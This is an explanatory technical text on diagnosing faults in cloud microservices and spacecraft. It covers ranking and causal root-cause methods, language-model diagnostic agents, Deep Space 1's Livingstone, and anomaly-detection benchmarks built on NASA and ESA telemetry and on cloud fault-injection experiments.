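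Many cloud applications consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. Faults usually spread quickly and against the direction of the calls, from a slow service to those waiting for it. In *BARO*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) deliberately broke services in three test applications and usually saw symptoms in the metrics within one to three seconds.

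### A slow database and a failing checkout

Suppose the web shop whose database ran out of disk space also has a front page, a checkout service and a payment service. The front page calls checkout, which reads the database and then calls payment. Each order needs 40 database queries, one after another, which normally take 20 milliseconds each, or 0.8 seconds in total. Once the disk is full, the average query takes 80 milliseconds, so the 40 take about 3.2 seconds. Checkout times out after 3 seconds, so most orders fail.

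| Metric | Normal mean | Standard deviation | During the outage | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query time | 20 ms | 5 ms | 80 ms | 12 |
| Checkout error rate | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 60.2% | 600 |
| Front page error rate | 0.1% | 0.05 points | 6.1% | 120 |
| Requests to payment per minute | 500 | 25 | 200 | −12 |

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the new value and the normal mean. Checkout's z-score is 50 times the database's, partly because checkout's error rate normally varies very little, and partly because the time limit turns a fourfold slowdown into a 300-fold rise in errors.

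A full diagnosis would include the component (the database), the kind of fault (a full disk) and the chain of events. Here the full disk slowed the queries, the slow queries made checkout time out, and the failed orders caused errors on the front page and reduced the load on payment. An engineer who knew only the component might restart the database, which would leave the disk full.

In the strict sense, root-cause localisation means finding only the component that caused a failure. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from classifying failures by type, such as network congestion or an overloaded processor. The component can be a whole service, one running copy of it (a pod) or the machine that hosts it (a node). If a single overloaded pod causes a delay, that pod is the root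 cause, even if its service and machine also show symptoms. According to the survey of AIOps research by Zhang and colleagues, some methods find the cause of a problem and others find the components involved, so operators have to run several to get a complete answer.

### Model-based diagnosis on Deep Space 1

Spacecraft engineers know how their vehicle's parts connect, and a diagnosis program can use that knowledge directly. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) introduced one such program, Livingstone, which flew on Deep Space 1 in 1999. Its users list a few modes for each component and describe how the component behaves in each. A valve, for instance, can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and nothing flows through it when it is closed or stuck closed. These descriptions are deliberately coarse. Users don't have to model exact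 pressures or currents, because separate monitoring software converts sensor readings into classes such as low, nominal and high.

After each command, Livingstone predicts what the sensors should show if everything works. If the readings contradict the prediction, it searches for the most probable combination of component modes that is consistent with the readings. Because failures are rare, this is usually the combination with the fewest failures.

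For example, a spacecraft commands a valve to open, but the flow sensor reports no flow. That reading would be normal without the command. Here, the valve sticks closed 1% of the time and the sensor sticks at "no flow" 0.2% of the time, independently of each other. There are three possible explanations: only the valve failed, only the sensor failed, or both failed.

| Explanation | Probability before the reading | Share after the reading |
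|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck, sensor healthy | 0.01 × 0.998 = 0.00998 | 83.3% |
| Valve healthy, sensor stuck | 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.00198 | 16.5% |
| Both stuck | 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002 | 0.2% |

The valve is the most likely cause. Now suppose an accelerometer, which falsely shows thrust only once in 1,000 times, shows that the engine is producing thrust. Fuel must be flowing, unless the accelerometer has failed too. A valve fault would now explain the readings only if the accelerometer had also failed, and the probability of both failures is about 0.00001. A flow sensor fault would still explain them on its own, so the probability that the sensor is the cause rises to about 99.5%.

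A program can check every combination of modes when there are only two components. Williams and Nayak's model of a simulated spacecraft had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10^43 combinations. Livingstone tries the most probable combinations first. When one contradicts the readings, it identifies the part responsible, such as "valve healthy and sensor healthy", and skips every other combination that contains that part. In each of seven failure scenarios, it checked between 4 and 16 combinations.

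Livingstone usually ended with two or three leading explanations rather than one, because spacecraft carry few sensors to save weight. That is often good enough. In one Deep Space 1 scenario, it inferred from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed. It could not determine which, but the same change of control mode would compensate for either.

Livingstone ran on Deep Space 1 in May 1999 as part of Remote Agent, an experimental program that also planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that all the failures Livingstone diagnosed were simulated. The team fed it false readings that imitated a camera switch stuck on, a communication failure on the data bus and a stuck thruster valve. The flight showed that the reasoning worked on a spacecraft's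 computer, but it is weak evidence about real hardware faults. A real problem arose when a software error lost one reading about the ion engine, which left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The wrong estimate did no harm, and Bernard and colleagues write that resending the readings periodically would have avoided it.

The search is exhaustive only within the model. If the engineers had left out the electronics board shared by the two sets of motors, Livingstone would have had to diagnose the board's failure as two simultaneous faults elsewhere. Every modelled component that can fail has an "unknown" mode, which is consistent with any behaviour, so the program can detect that a part has failed in a way nobody foresaw. Slow drift is harder to detect. If the monitoring software had classed every temperature within limits as nominal, Livingstone would have had no anomaly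 to diagnose for most of the two months in which the XMM-Newton thermostat was failing.

Somebody also has to write the model and keep it correct. This is practical for a spacecraft, whose wiring stays the same after launch. It is much harder for a cloud service that changes every day, so most cloud methods work from the telemetry itself.

### Ranking by deviation

The simplest cloud methods rank metrics by how far they have moved. NSigma computes the z-scores in the shop's table and puts the largest first. BARO, the method of Pham and colleagues, first looks for the moment when the response times and error rates change together. It treats everything before that moment as normal, then gives each metric the score

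score = max |x − median| / IQR

where x runs over the values after the change. The median and the interquartile range (IQR), which is the width of the middle half of the values, come from the normal period.

In the invented outage, NSigma ranks checkout first, the front page second and the database third. If the interquartile ranges are 6 milliseconds, 0.12 points, 0.06 points and 30 requests, BARO scores the database 10, checkout 500, the front page 100 and payment 10. An engineer working down either list would inspect checkout and the front page, which are both healthy, before the faulty database.

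BARO uses medians, so a badly timed alarm has little effect on its results. For example, if the alarm comes ten minutes late, 10 of the 100 minutes treated as normal belong to the outage. Checkout's z-score then falls from 600 to 3 and the database's to 2.9, so NSigma can hardly separate them. BARO would still score checkout far above the database. In this case its result would be more consistent than NSigma's but no more correct, since both methods rank checkout first.

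Ranking works better when the shop measures something close to the fault. Suppose it also records free disk space, which normally stays at 40% with an interquartile range of 0.06 points, until a runaway log file fills the disk within minutes. BARO's score for that metric is 40 / 0.06, or 667. The database now ranks first, and the metric also suggests the kind of fault. This depends on counting falls as well as rises. Pham and colleagues' formula does, but in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran versions of NSigma and BARO that kept the sign of the change, so a metric that collapsed ranked near the bottom.

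A ranking also cannot include components that have no metrics. Pham and colleagues describe a misconfigured firewall that disrupts two services at once. BARO would rank both services at the top, and the operator would have to find what they have in common.

### Following the calls

When engineers diagnose a fault by hand, they often use the structure of the system. Zhang, Jia and colleagues refined their account of manual diagnosis in interviews with 15 developers and reliability engineers. In that account, engineers start from an abnormal request and follow its trace to the services it called, then the services those called, until they reach the deepest abnormal one. They then check whether the fault lies in one pod, the whole service or the machine, and use metrics and logs to separate the cause from its effects.

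MicroRCA automates part of the search for an alarm's cause. According to Pham and colleagues, it builds a graph of the system, keeps the abnormal part and runs a random walk over it. The program moves at random from one service to another, usually with a higher chance of moving to suspicious ones, and ranks the services by how often it visits each.

In the shop, payment is excluded because it is neither slow nor producing errors. Suppose the walk always moves from the front page to checkout. From checkout, it moves to the database 80% of the time and back to the front page 20% of the time. At the database, it stays 60% of the time and returns to checkout 40% of the time. In the long run, the walk spends 62.5% of its steps at the database, 31% at checkout and 6% at the front page. The database, which it visits most, is the correct root cause, although checkout's z-score is 50 times as large.

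These probabilities are invented, and a real method would derive them from the telemetry. Favouring moves down the call chain assumes that faults travel from the called service to the caller. If a faulty checkout release sent ten times as many queries and overloaded the database, the same walk would still identify the database as the cause. A walk can also miss faults that spread outside the call graph, for example when two unrelated services compete for the same machine's memory.

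### Finding what changed by itself

Causal methods try to find the component whose own behaviour changed, after allowing for changes in whatever influences it. They use a causal graph, in which an arrow from one metric to another means that the first influences the second. In the shop, one arrow runs from query time to checkout's response time, and another runs from that response time to checkout's error rate.

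*Causal Inference-Based Root Cause Analysis for Online Service Systems with Intervention Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents CIRCA, which builds the graph from knowledge of the system and uses regression to test whether each metric still has its usual relationship to its causes. In the shop, checkout's response time is normally about 40 times the query time, so the predicted time during the outage is 3.2 seconds. If checkout averages 2.9 seconds because it times out at 3 seconds, and the usual prediction error is 0.15 seconds, its z-score is only −2. The number of requests does not explain the database's slowdown, so the database keeps its z-score of 12 and ranks first.

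The error rate could spoil this result. If no query average ever exceeded 35 milliseconds in the past, the regression has no examples of time-outs and will probably predict an error rate near 0.2%. The real rate of 60.2% then looks like a change in checkout itself, with a z-score near 600. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery*, Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues similarly criticise methods that assume simple relationships, because response times can climb steeply once a system is overloaded. They also object to one of CIRCA's rules for drawing arrows, that traffic at a called service affects the caller's response time. This is true only if the caller waits for a reply.

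The RCD method uses the data to find which metrics changed on their own, rather than because other metrics changed. It treats a failure as an intervention, an outside change to how one metric responds to its causes. It adds a variable that is 0 in the normal period and 1 during the failure, then looks for metrics that remain linked to this variable no matter which other metrics it holds constant.

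To see how this separates cause from symptom, suppose the shop's history includes some earlier slow periods. The next table groups the minutes by whether the database was slow and whether checkout was failing.

| | Normal period (1,000 minutes) | Outage (100 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes with a slow database | 50 (5%) | 90 (90%) |
| Checkout failing, when the database was slow | 40 of 50 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
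| Database slow, when checkout was failing | 40 of 59 (68%) | 72 of 72 (100%) |

When the database is slow, checkout fails in 80% of minutes in both periods, so its behaviour does not change once the program allows for the database. The database's behaviour still changes after the program allows for checkout, so RCD would keep the database as a possible cause and discard checkout. If the database had never been slow before, there would be no earlier slow minutes to compare, and the data might not show which one was the cause.

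Testing every combination of metrics would take too long in a large system. RCD divides the metrics at random into small groups, finds possible causes in each, pools them and repeats the process. Checkout might remain a candidate after the first round if the database is in another group, but a later round should rule it out. RCD also tests only the links to the failure variable and does not learn the rest of the graph, so it identifies possible causes but not the chain of events.

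Ikram and colleagues prove that this finds the true root causes under strong assumptions. There must be no hidden common causes, so an unmeasured machine that slows down both checkout and the database would break the guarantee. Real dependences must show up in the statistics, not cancel out. The independence tests must also be perfect, which is unrealistic for a short outage, because a ten-minute failure recorded once a minute provides only ten rows of data. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery*, Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu address this shortage by learning part of the causal graph before any failure, when data are plentiful.

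### Language-model agents

A language-model agent investigates by requesting data, reading the result and choosing what to request next. It works through a harness, a program that feeds it data and carries out its actions. One harness that Bi and colleagues tested gives the model the incident's time period, a list of components, and tools for running database queries on the raw telemetry. After at most 100 calls, the model submits a ranked list of suspects.

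In the shop, such an agent might count failed calls by service and find that checkout had the most. It could then search checkout's logs and find thousands of lines about database queries timing out. Next, it could compare query times before and during the outage, confirm that the number of queries had not risen, and find a message in the database's log that no disk space was left. It would then have identified the component, the kind of fault and the chain of events. The log messages are useful here because they directly record which service was waiting for which.

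In that harness the model is free to choose every step. Other agents follow a partly fixed procedure. FoA matches the incident to a written checklist, and the model works through its steps. In RCA-Agent, one model, which never sees the data, directs another that writes the analysis code. DecompRCA's program narrows the candidates to 15 without using the model, which only ranks them. Bi and colleagues calculated that the program prescribed about half of the model calls in FoA, 29% in RCA-Agent and all of them in DecompRCA.

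A fixed procedure makes an investigation more predictable and can force a check that the model might otherwise skip. But if the chosen checklist has no step for reading logs, the agent will miss the message about the disk. In Bi and colleagues' tests, agents that chose their own steps were more accurate.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue that when a model investigates freely, the growing record of past steps can make the decisive evidence hard to find. Each further step also takes time, and models tend to blame an intermediate service, such as checkout in the shop example. Their system, RCLAgent, gives each call in a trace its own agent. That agent checks the logs and metrics for its call, reads short reports from the agents below it and passes its conclusion upwards. Separate branches run in parallel. This design depends on the trace containing the relevant calls, and a service that has stopped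 receiving calls may be missing from it.

An agent can also name the right component for the wrong reason. If it identified the slow database but blamed a surge in customers instead of the full disk, its answer would still count as correct in a test that scores only the component. An engineer who acted on that answer would add computing capacity rather than free disk space.

### Timing and rollbacks

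When a service fails two minutes after a new release, the release is worth suspecting, but the timing may be a coincidence. If a company makes 48 releases a day at random times, an average of one every half hour, the chance that at least one falls in the ten minutes before an unrelated fault is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%. The order of alarms can mislead too. If symptoms spread within three seconds and the monitor records one value a minute, cause and effect appear in the same reading.

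Some methods use timing more systematically. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (2024) describes RUN, which builds its graph using Granger causality, a test of whether the past values of one metric improve predictions of another. One metric can predict another without affecting it. If a backup job slows the reporting service immediately and checkout a minute later, the reporting service's delays will predict checkout's, but fixing the reporting service would not help checkout.

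An intervention provides stronger evidence because it changes one thing and shows the effect. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* sets two conditions for a root cause: it must be abnormal, and the failure must disappear if the cause returns to normal. A program can estimate the second condition from a model of the system, but such a model is trained on few failures and may be unreliable under abnormal conditions. The paper's method therefore queries its model only at ordinary values. Engineers can test the second condition on the real system by rolling back a release. If errors stop when they restore the previous release and return when they reinstall the new one, coincidence is unlikely. A single recovery is weaker evidence because a rollback usually also restarts the service, and the restart may have fixed the problem.

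An intervention on a spacecraft can have side effects that nobody is there to correct. Resetting Deep Space 1's shared electronics board might have fixed a fault in the engine's pointing system, but it would also have interrupted control of the solar panels.

A failure may have more than one cause even if a rollback fixes it. Suppose the shop's latest checkout release had doubled the queries per order from 20 to 40. With the old release, an order would take only 1.6 seconds even on the slow database, so a rollback would end the errors while the disk stayed full. The outage would have required both the full disk and the extra queries, and a method that assumes one root cause per failure would have to omit one.

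## Tests on recorded spacecraft telemetry

Engineers can test a monitor without risk to a spacecraft by replaying old telemetry and comparing the monitor's alarms with the anomalies that people have marked in it. These tests mostly measure detection, and the closest they come to root-cause localisation is checking whether the monitor lists the right channels.

### Anomalies from two NASA missions

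Hundman and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2018, together with their LSTM method. The test's 105 anomalies came from 47 incident reports on the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover, and affected 82 channels. Where several anomalies looked very similar, the researchers kept only one.

The test for each channel covered about five days of data, from three days before the main anomaly to two days after it. The network was trained on the two days before that period, or longer if data were scarce. An alarm counted as correct if any part of it overlapped a marked anomaly. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

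| | Anomalies | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP, with pruning | 69 | 59 | 10 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Curiosity, with pruning | 36 | 25 | 2 | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| Both, with pruning | 105 | 84 | 12 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Both, without pruning | 105 | 89 | 93 | 48.9% | 84.8% |

Pruning, which reclassifies weak alarms as normal, removed 81 of the 93 false alarms and lost only five real anomalies. An alternative threshold that assumed normally distributed errors, applied to the same forecasts, reached the same precision of 87.5% but found only 66.7% of the anomalies.

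Recall was lower on Curiosity because a rover's work varies more than a mapping satellite's, and two days of training data did not cover everything the rover did. Recall was also lower for contextual anomalies (69.0%) than for point anomalies (90.3%), which is a drawback for operators because well-set limits would catch most point anomalies anyway.

Hundman and colleagues warn that their precision figures are too optimistic because they tested only channels that had an anomaly within the five days sampled. In the SMAP test, the detector raised ten false alarms over 429,735 one-minute values, equivalent to about 298 days of telemetry from a single channel. At that rate, a monitor watching 700 channels would raise about 23 false alarms a day. This estimate is rough, because channels with a known anomaly may be noisier than the rest, but it shows how precision could fall from 85.5% in the test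 to a very low figure in operation.

Many later papers used the same data to compare new methods, although other researchers have found serious defects in them.

### Curiosity's drives

Sabzehi and Rollins trained their autoencoder on straight drives from Curiosity's first 3,815 Martian days and tested it on about 850 metres of later driving. Nobody had marked anomalies in those later drives. Sabzehi and Rollins examined each flagged window using telemetry plots and a simulation of the rover's movements.

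The version with acceleration data raised six flags. In five cases the rover had dropped off a rock, and in the sixth they found nothing unusual. The version without acceleration data raised 22 flags:

- eight for a wheel lifting off the ground
- six for planned motor calibrations
- five for severe wheel slip
- one for a wheel pushing against a rock it could not climb
- two for which they found no unusual behaviour

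The precision of these 28 flags depends on what counts as a correct flag. If any unusual behaviour counts, 25 flags were correct, or 89%. If calibrations, which are rare but nominal, count as false alarms, precision falls to 68%. The mobility team judged that none of the flagged events endangered the rover, so the monitor's precision as a warning of danger was zero.

Some of the harmless flags were still useful, because people reviewing a drive often overlook drops and lifted wheels, and a fall from a rock higher than 20 centimetres could damage the rover. But Sabzehi and Rollins did not search the unflagged windows for missed anomalies, so they could measure recall only for the motor calibrations, all of which the monitor flagged. They also knew what the monitor had flagged when they judged each case, which may have made it easier to see something unusual.

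### The European Space Agency benchmark

Kotowski and colleagues built a much larger test with ESA's operations engineers. They surveyed the engineers to find missions with anomalies that were hard to catch using fixed limits, and chose three. They left one out of the benchmark because it had few anomalies, all easy to detect, and many gaps in its data. The other two missions are anonymous.

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
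|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Channels | 76 | 100 |
| Channels monitored for anomalies | 58 | 47 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |
| Communication gaps | 4 | 0 |

Of the 844 marked events, 691 (82%) are rare nominal events, mostly from Mission 2. Each mission has about 775 million readings. Monitors are trained on the first half of each record and tested on the second half, so they never learn from data recorded after the test period.

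ESA's incident reports were a poor source of labels because they usually gave approximate times, named only a few of the affected channels and often omitted familiar events. The machine-learning team therefore went through the whole record, ran several detection algorithms on it and asked the engineers about anything suspicious. According to Kotowski and colleagues, most of the unreported outliers turned out to be planned or commanded, but the search also uncovered anomalies that people had overlooked. The resulting labels are probably more complete than an incident archive, but an event that neither the engineers nor the algorithms noticed is still labelled as normal.

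### Nine requirements

The engineers and the machine-learning team also agreed on nine requirements for a monitor.

| A monitor should | Reason |
|---|---|
| Give a yes-or-no answer | Engineers cannot act on an abstract score |
| Work as data arrive, without later readings | Operators do not have future data |
| Model dependencies between channels | Some anomalies are visible only across several channels |
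| Learn from past anomalies | Some kinds of anomaly recur |
| List the affected channels | This saves work and makes the alarm easier to trust |
| Use commands and auxiliary channels as inputs only | They help to explain a change but need no alarms of their own |
| Remember rare nominal events | Only the first event of each kind may raise an alarm |
| Handle irregular timing and gaps | Filling gaps can create false anomalies |
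| Run on one powerful PC | Control rooms seldom have access to large computing systems |

The benchmark's 2024 and 2025 papers each make two of these mandatory. Both require a monitor to give a yes-or-no answer. The 2024 paper also requires it to work as data arrive, while the 2025 paper requires it to model dependencies between channels.

None of the 20 shortlisted methods could explicitly learn rare nominal events or handle irregular timing. Most methods need evenly spaced readings, so the benchmark's software fills each gap with the last known value. If a temperature falls by 8 degrees during a two-hour gap, the filled series stays flat for two hours and then drops 8 degrees in one step, which a monitor could easily mistake for a fault.

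### The corrected score

The benchmark's main score is the F0.5 score for events, with precision reduced for time spent in false alarm. Let t_normal be the total length of normal time in the test, and t_false the part of it during which the monitor was in alarm. Then

corrected precision = TP / (TP + FP) × (1 − t_false / t_normal)

Corrected precision takes the place of ordinary precision in the F0.5 formula, and recall stays the same.

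Suppose a test contains 20 anomalies, and a monitor finds 12 of them and raises three false alarms. If the false alarms cover 2% of normal time, corrected precision is 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.78 and the score is 0.74. If they cover 40%, corrected precision falls to 0.48 and the score to 0.50.

Engineers ranked four qualities below this score: naming the affected subsystems and channels, raising one alarm per anomaly, starting the alarm at the right time, and covering the anomaly's whole duration. Kotowski and colleagues compare two methods on a quality only if the methods tie on everything ranked above it.

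The engineers considered an early alarm much worse than one that is late by the same amount, because if they investigate and find nothing wrong yet, they are likely to dismiss the alarm as false. Early alarms are a weakness of the LSTM method with pruning. On a set of six Mission 1 channels, only 14% of its correct alarms started after the anomaly had begun.

### What the baseline tests found

Kotowski and colleagues tested eight methods, mostly with default settings, to show how typical methods perform rather than to find the best possible one. They ran most of the methods both on all channels and on a smaller set of channels from one subsystem of each mission. The table gives the method with the highest F0.5 score in each test.

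| Test | Best method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | LSTM with pruning | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Mission 1, all channels | LSTM with pruning | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Windowed isolation forest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Five standard deviations | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

An isolation forest scores a reading by how few random splits separate it from the rest of the data. An even simpler method, which flags any value more than five standard deviations from the channel's normal mean, performed best on all of Mission 2's channels, ahead of both neural networks in the test.

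On the six Mission 1 channels, the LSTM method without pruning had a precision of 0.148 and a recall of 0.894. Pruning raised precision to 0.999 but cut recall to 0.424, so it removed nearly all the false alarms and more than half of the correct ones. On the NASA data, pruning had removed only five of 89 correct detections, so an engineer could not have predicted the loss on Mission 1 from those results.

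However, these scores count rare nominal events among those a monitor should detect, because none of the methods could explicitly distinguish them from anomalies. Operators do not want repeated alarms for such events, so some of the misses may have been desirable. When Kotowski and colleagues counted only anomalies, the pruned method scored 0.968 on the six channels. If its precision was still close to 1, it must have found about 86% of the anomalies.

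The same distinction makes the Mission 2 result much less impressive. The 11 channels contain mainly rare nominal events with large, sudden changes, which the isolation forest could easily detect. Its score of 0.949 therefore mostly measures how well it flags events such as commanded manoeuvres. The test half of the full Mission 2 record contains only nine real anomalies, and no method accurately identified them among the hundreds of rare nominal events. The isolation forest also raised an average of 4.6 separate alarms per detected event, and the main score does not penalise these repeated alarms.

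Performance fell sharply when the methods had to monitor every channel. A precision of 0.050 means roughly 19 false alarms for each correct one. Part of the reason is that more channels give more chances for a false alarm. If each channel independently has a false alarm on 1% of days, six channels produce at least one on 6% of days, and 58 channels on 44%. Connections between channels made this worse, because one false detection often spread to many irrelevant channels.

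The two sets of channels contain different events, so scores on them are not strictly comparable. To control for this, Kotowski and colleagues trained methods on all channels and tested them on the small sets. The LSTM method's precision was still much worse than when it was trained on the small sets alone.

### The competition and the studies of 2026

By May 2025, the benchmark's team had started a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The competition used data from Mission 1 and treated rare nominal events as anomalies. Entrants could see their scores on 35% of the hidden test data while the competition was open, and the final ranking depended on the other 65%.

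*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) describes an entry that came first on the visible part, with 0.931, and third on the final part, with 0.853. The entry learned from marked anomalies, which the baseline methods could not do in the same way, and combined detectors working on segments of 50, 1,000 and 2,000 time steps. A version without the longest segments would have scored lower on the visible part, with 0.856, but higher on the final part, with 0.900, so gaps of a few hundredths between entries may mean little. Another version fell from 0.587 on the visible part to 0.243 on the final part.

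Several studies in 2026 reported much better results than the original baselines. The next table gives Mission 1 results and the main reason for caution in comparing each one.

| Source and method | Channels | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Difference in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues, LSTM with pruning | 6 | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 | Original baseline |
| Goetze and colleagues, convolutional forecaster | 6 | 0.998 | 0.723 | 0.927 | 60-second tolerance |
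| Kotowski and colleagues, LSTM with pruning | All | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 | Original baseline |
| Nguyen and colleagues, graph attention network | All | 0.832 | 0.627 | 0.781 | No correction for time in false alarm |
| Alcarria and colleagues, LSTM autoencoder | All | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.700 | Tested on nearly the whole record |

The convolutional forecaster of Goetze and colleagues raised recall from 42% to 72% with almost no loss of precision. Some of that gain may come from their more lenient scoring, which merges events less than 60 seconds apart and accepts slightly early alarms. Their small version for use on a spacecraft still had 99.9% precision, with 61.6% recall. A network of the same type, which they trained to label telemetry directly as normal or anomalous, found only 36.9% of events, so learning from labelled anomalies did not guarantee better results.

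On Mission 1, the graph attention network of Nguyen and colleagues detected about 1% of events with six channels and 63% with all channels. This reverses the baseline pattern, in which adding channels mainly added false alarms, and suggests that a network trained on labelled examples can learn which changes to ignore. On Mission 2, however, the best F0.5 score fell from 0.712 with 11 channels to 0.279 with all channels. These results need some caution because the published figures for another of their networks are identical to four decimal places in two tests, one on each mission, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

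Alcarria and colleagues retrained their system monthly without labels, and it scored 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2. They cite an earlier unsupervised system from industry that scored 0.424 on Mission 1 and 0.882 on Mission 2, but the two systems were tested on different periods.

Alcarria and colleagues also compare their results with baseline scores of 0.786 and 0.949, which they attribute to supervised methods. Those scores come from the pruned LSTM and the isolation forest, neither of which was trained on labelled anomalies, so the claim to have narrowed the gap with supervised methods is based on a mistake. The baseline scores also came from small sets of channels, whereas Alcarria and colleagues' monitor used all of them.

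Their Mission 2 monitor also had a practical problem that the F0.5 score does not show. It was in alarm for about 20% of normal time, equivalent to eight of the 40 months tested, compared with 2.3% on Mission 1. Merging alarms less than six hours apart may have lengthened them, but an engineer who saw an alarm that often would probably start to ignore it.

These studies suggest that monitors have improved considerably on the all-channel test for Mission 1. The original precision was so low that scoring differences are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The evidence for progress on Mission 2 is weaker. Operators would benefit much more from a method that reliably found that mission's few real anomalies while ignoring familiar manoeuvres than from another high score for all events combined.

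### Language models on satellite data

Liu, Luo and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could detect faults without training on a particular spacecraft (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, 2026). Most of their data came from a simulated satellite, which let them choose the faults. They froze a sensor's output, shifted it by a constant amount or made it drift from the true value. The faults affected star sensors, which measure the satellite's orientation from the stars, and gyroscopes, which measure its rotation.

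Some tasks involved one channel and others involved several. In half of the multichannel tasks, the faulty sensor helped to steer the satellite, so its errors spread to other channels. In the rest, the fault was in a backup sensor and stayed isolated.

Two openly available models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, were tested in two ways. The model either picked out the anomalies in a series of numbers itself, or forecast the next numbers so that software could measure the error. Forecasting worked better overall. The next table gives those results as F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, alongside GCAD, a forecasting method trained on the satellite's normal data.

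| | Single channel | Several channels, isolated fault | Several channels, spreading fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GCAD | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Half of the test readings were anomalous, so a monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. The language models' F1 scores were only slightly above this on single channels and below it on multiple channels. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the models judged a whole stretch of data correctly. On multichannel tasks they did so 41% to 57% of the time, which is close to chance. The models often mistook normal fluctuations in healthy channels for anomalies.

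GCAD had an advantage in this comparison because Liu and colleagues reported the trained methods at their best F1 scores. The language models no longer represent the field well, since both versions date from the first half of 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since then. Liu and colleagues excluded closed commercial models because aerospace organisations often cannot send confidential telemetry to an outside service.

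Qwen3 was also tested on a real failure. On 12 July 2022, a gyroscope fault on a satellite spread through its steering system and eventually caused structural damage. Qwen3 received 2,000 seconds of telemetry with 45 values at each step, and the fault began halfway through. It raised an alarm promptly, but it had already raised two false alarms in the 1,000 normal seconds. That rate would amount to about 170 false alarms a day, though the estimate is very uncertain because the period was so short.

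Adding an example of normal telemetry to the prompt removed both false alarms. When the most similar stretch of past normal telemetry was added instead, the result was a false alarm more than four minutes long. The test included only one failure, so it cannot show whether either change would help in general.

### What replayed data cannot show

In a replay, researchers can count only the faults that somebody has marked. If a monitor detects a real fault that nobody marked, the test counts it as a false alarm, and if the monitor misses that fault, the test doesn't count the miss. Measured precision can therefore be too low, and measured recall too high.

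An alarm can also count as correct when it comes too late to help. On XMM-Newton, the fixed limit raised an alarm about two months after the thermostat began to fail. The overlap rule would count that alarm as a successful detection, just like one in the first week. ESA's timing score would distinguish the two, but it affects the ranking only when methods tie on all higher-priority criteria.

When a monitor is tested on recorded telemetry, its alarms cannot change how a fault develops. In a control room, an engineer might respond to an alarm by switching to a backup sensor, which could end the anomaly or cause a new problem. A replay also cannot measure whether the engineer would have read the alarm, how long it would have taken to rule out a false one, or whether an earlier warning would have prevented any loss. These factors determine how much harm false alarms and missed faults do.

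A monitor might also do better in use than in a replay of recorded telemetry. ESA's team removed the names of channels and commands and disguised the dates to protect the missions. Researchers therefore cannot match a heater command to the heater's temperature by name, or tell when high solar activity made disturbances more likely. Operators have this information and the mission plan, and could use them to suppress many alarms about planned events.

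The most serious faults are the hardest to test on recorded telemetry because they are rare. The Mission 2 test had nine anomalies, so a single detection changes recall by 11 percentage points. None of the events flagged in Curiosity's 850 metres of driving was dangerous, so the test gave no evidence that the autoencoder would detect a serious drive failure. Sabzehi and Rollins conclude that getting this evidence requires tests on a duplicate rover at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers can create severe anomalies without risking the rover on Mars.

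## Fault-injection experiments on cloud services

To test whether software can find the cause of a failure, researchers need failures whose cause they already know. In cloud computing they usually produce these by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking one part of a test application and recording the telemetry. They can do this hundreds of times to a copy of a web shop without harming a customer, but nobody would do it to a spacecraft in flight. Researchers use the recordings to test root-cause localisation, which replays of spacecraft telemetry hardly measure.

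### Breaking an application on purpose

Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *RCAEval*. They used three demonstration applications: two online shops, Online Boutique (12 services) and Sock Shop (15), and a booking system, Train Ticket (64). All three ran on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of machines and restarts them when they fail. A program simulated customers by sending 10 to 200 random requests a second. The researchers recorded a period of normal operation, injected a fault into a randomly selected service and recorded what followed.

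The researchers created resource shortages by running a tool inside one service to use up its processor time, memory, disk capacity or network connections. They created network faults by delaying or dropping the service's packets. They also added common programming mistakes to source code, such as a missing function call or a wrong return value. Each recording is labelled with the faulty service and the metric or log message that points to the fault.

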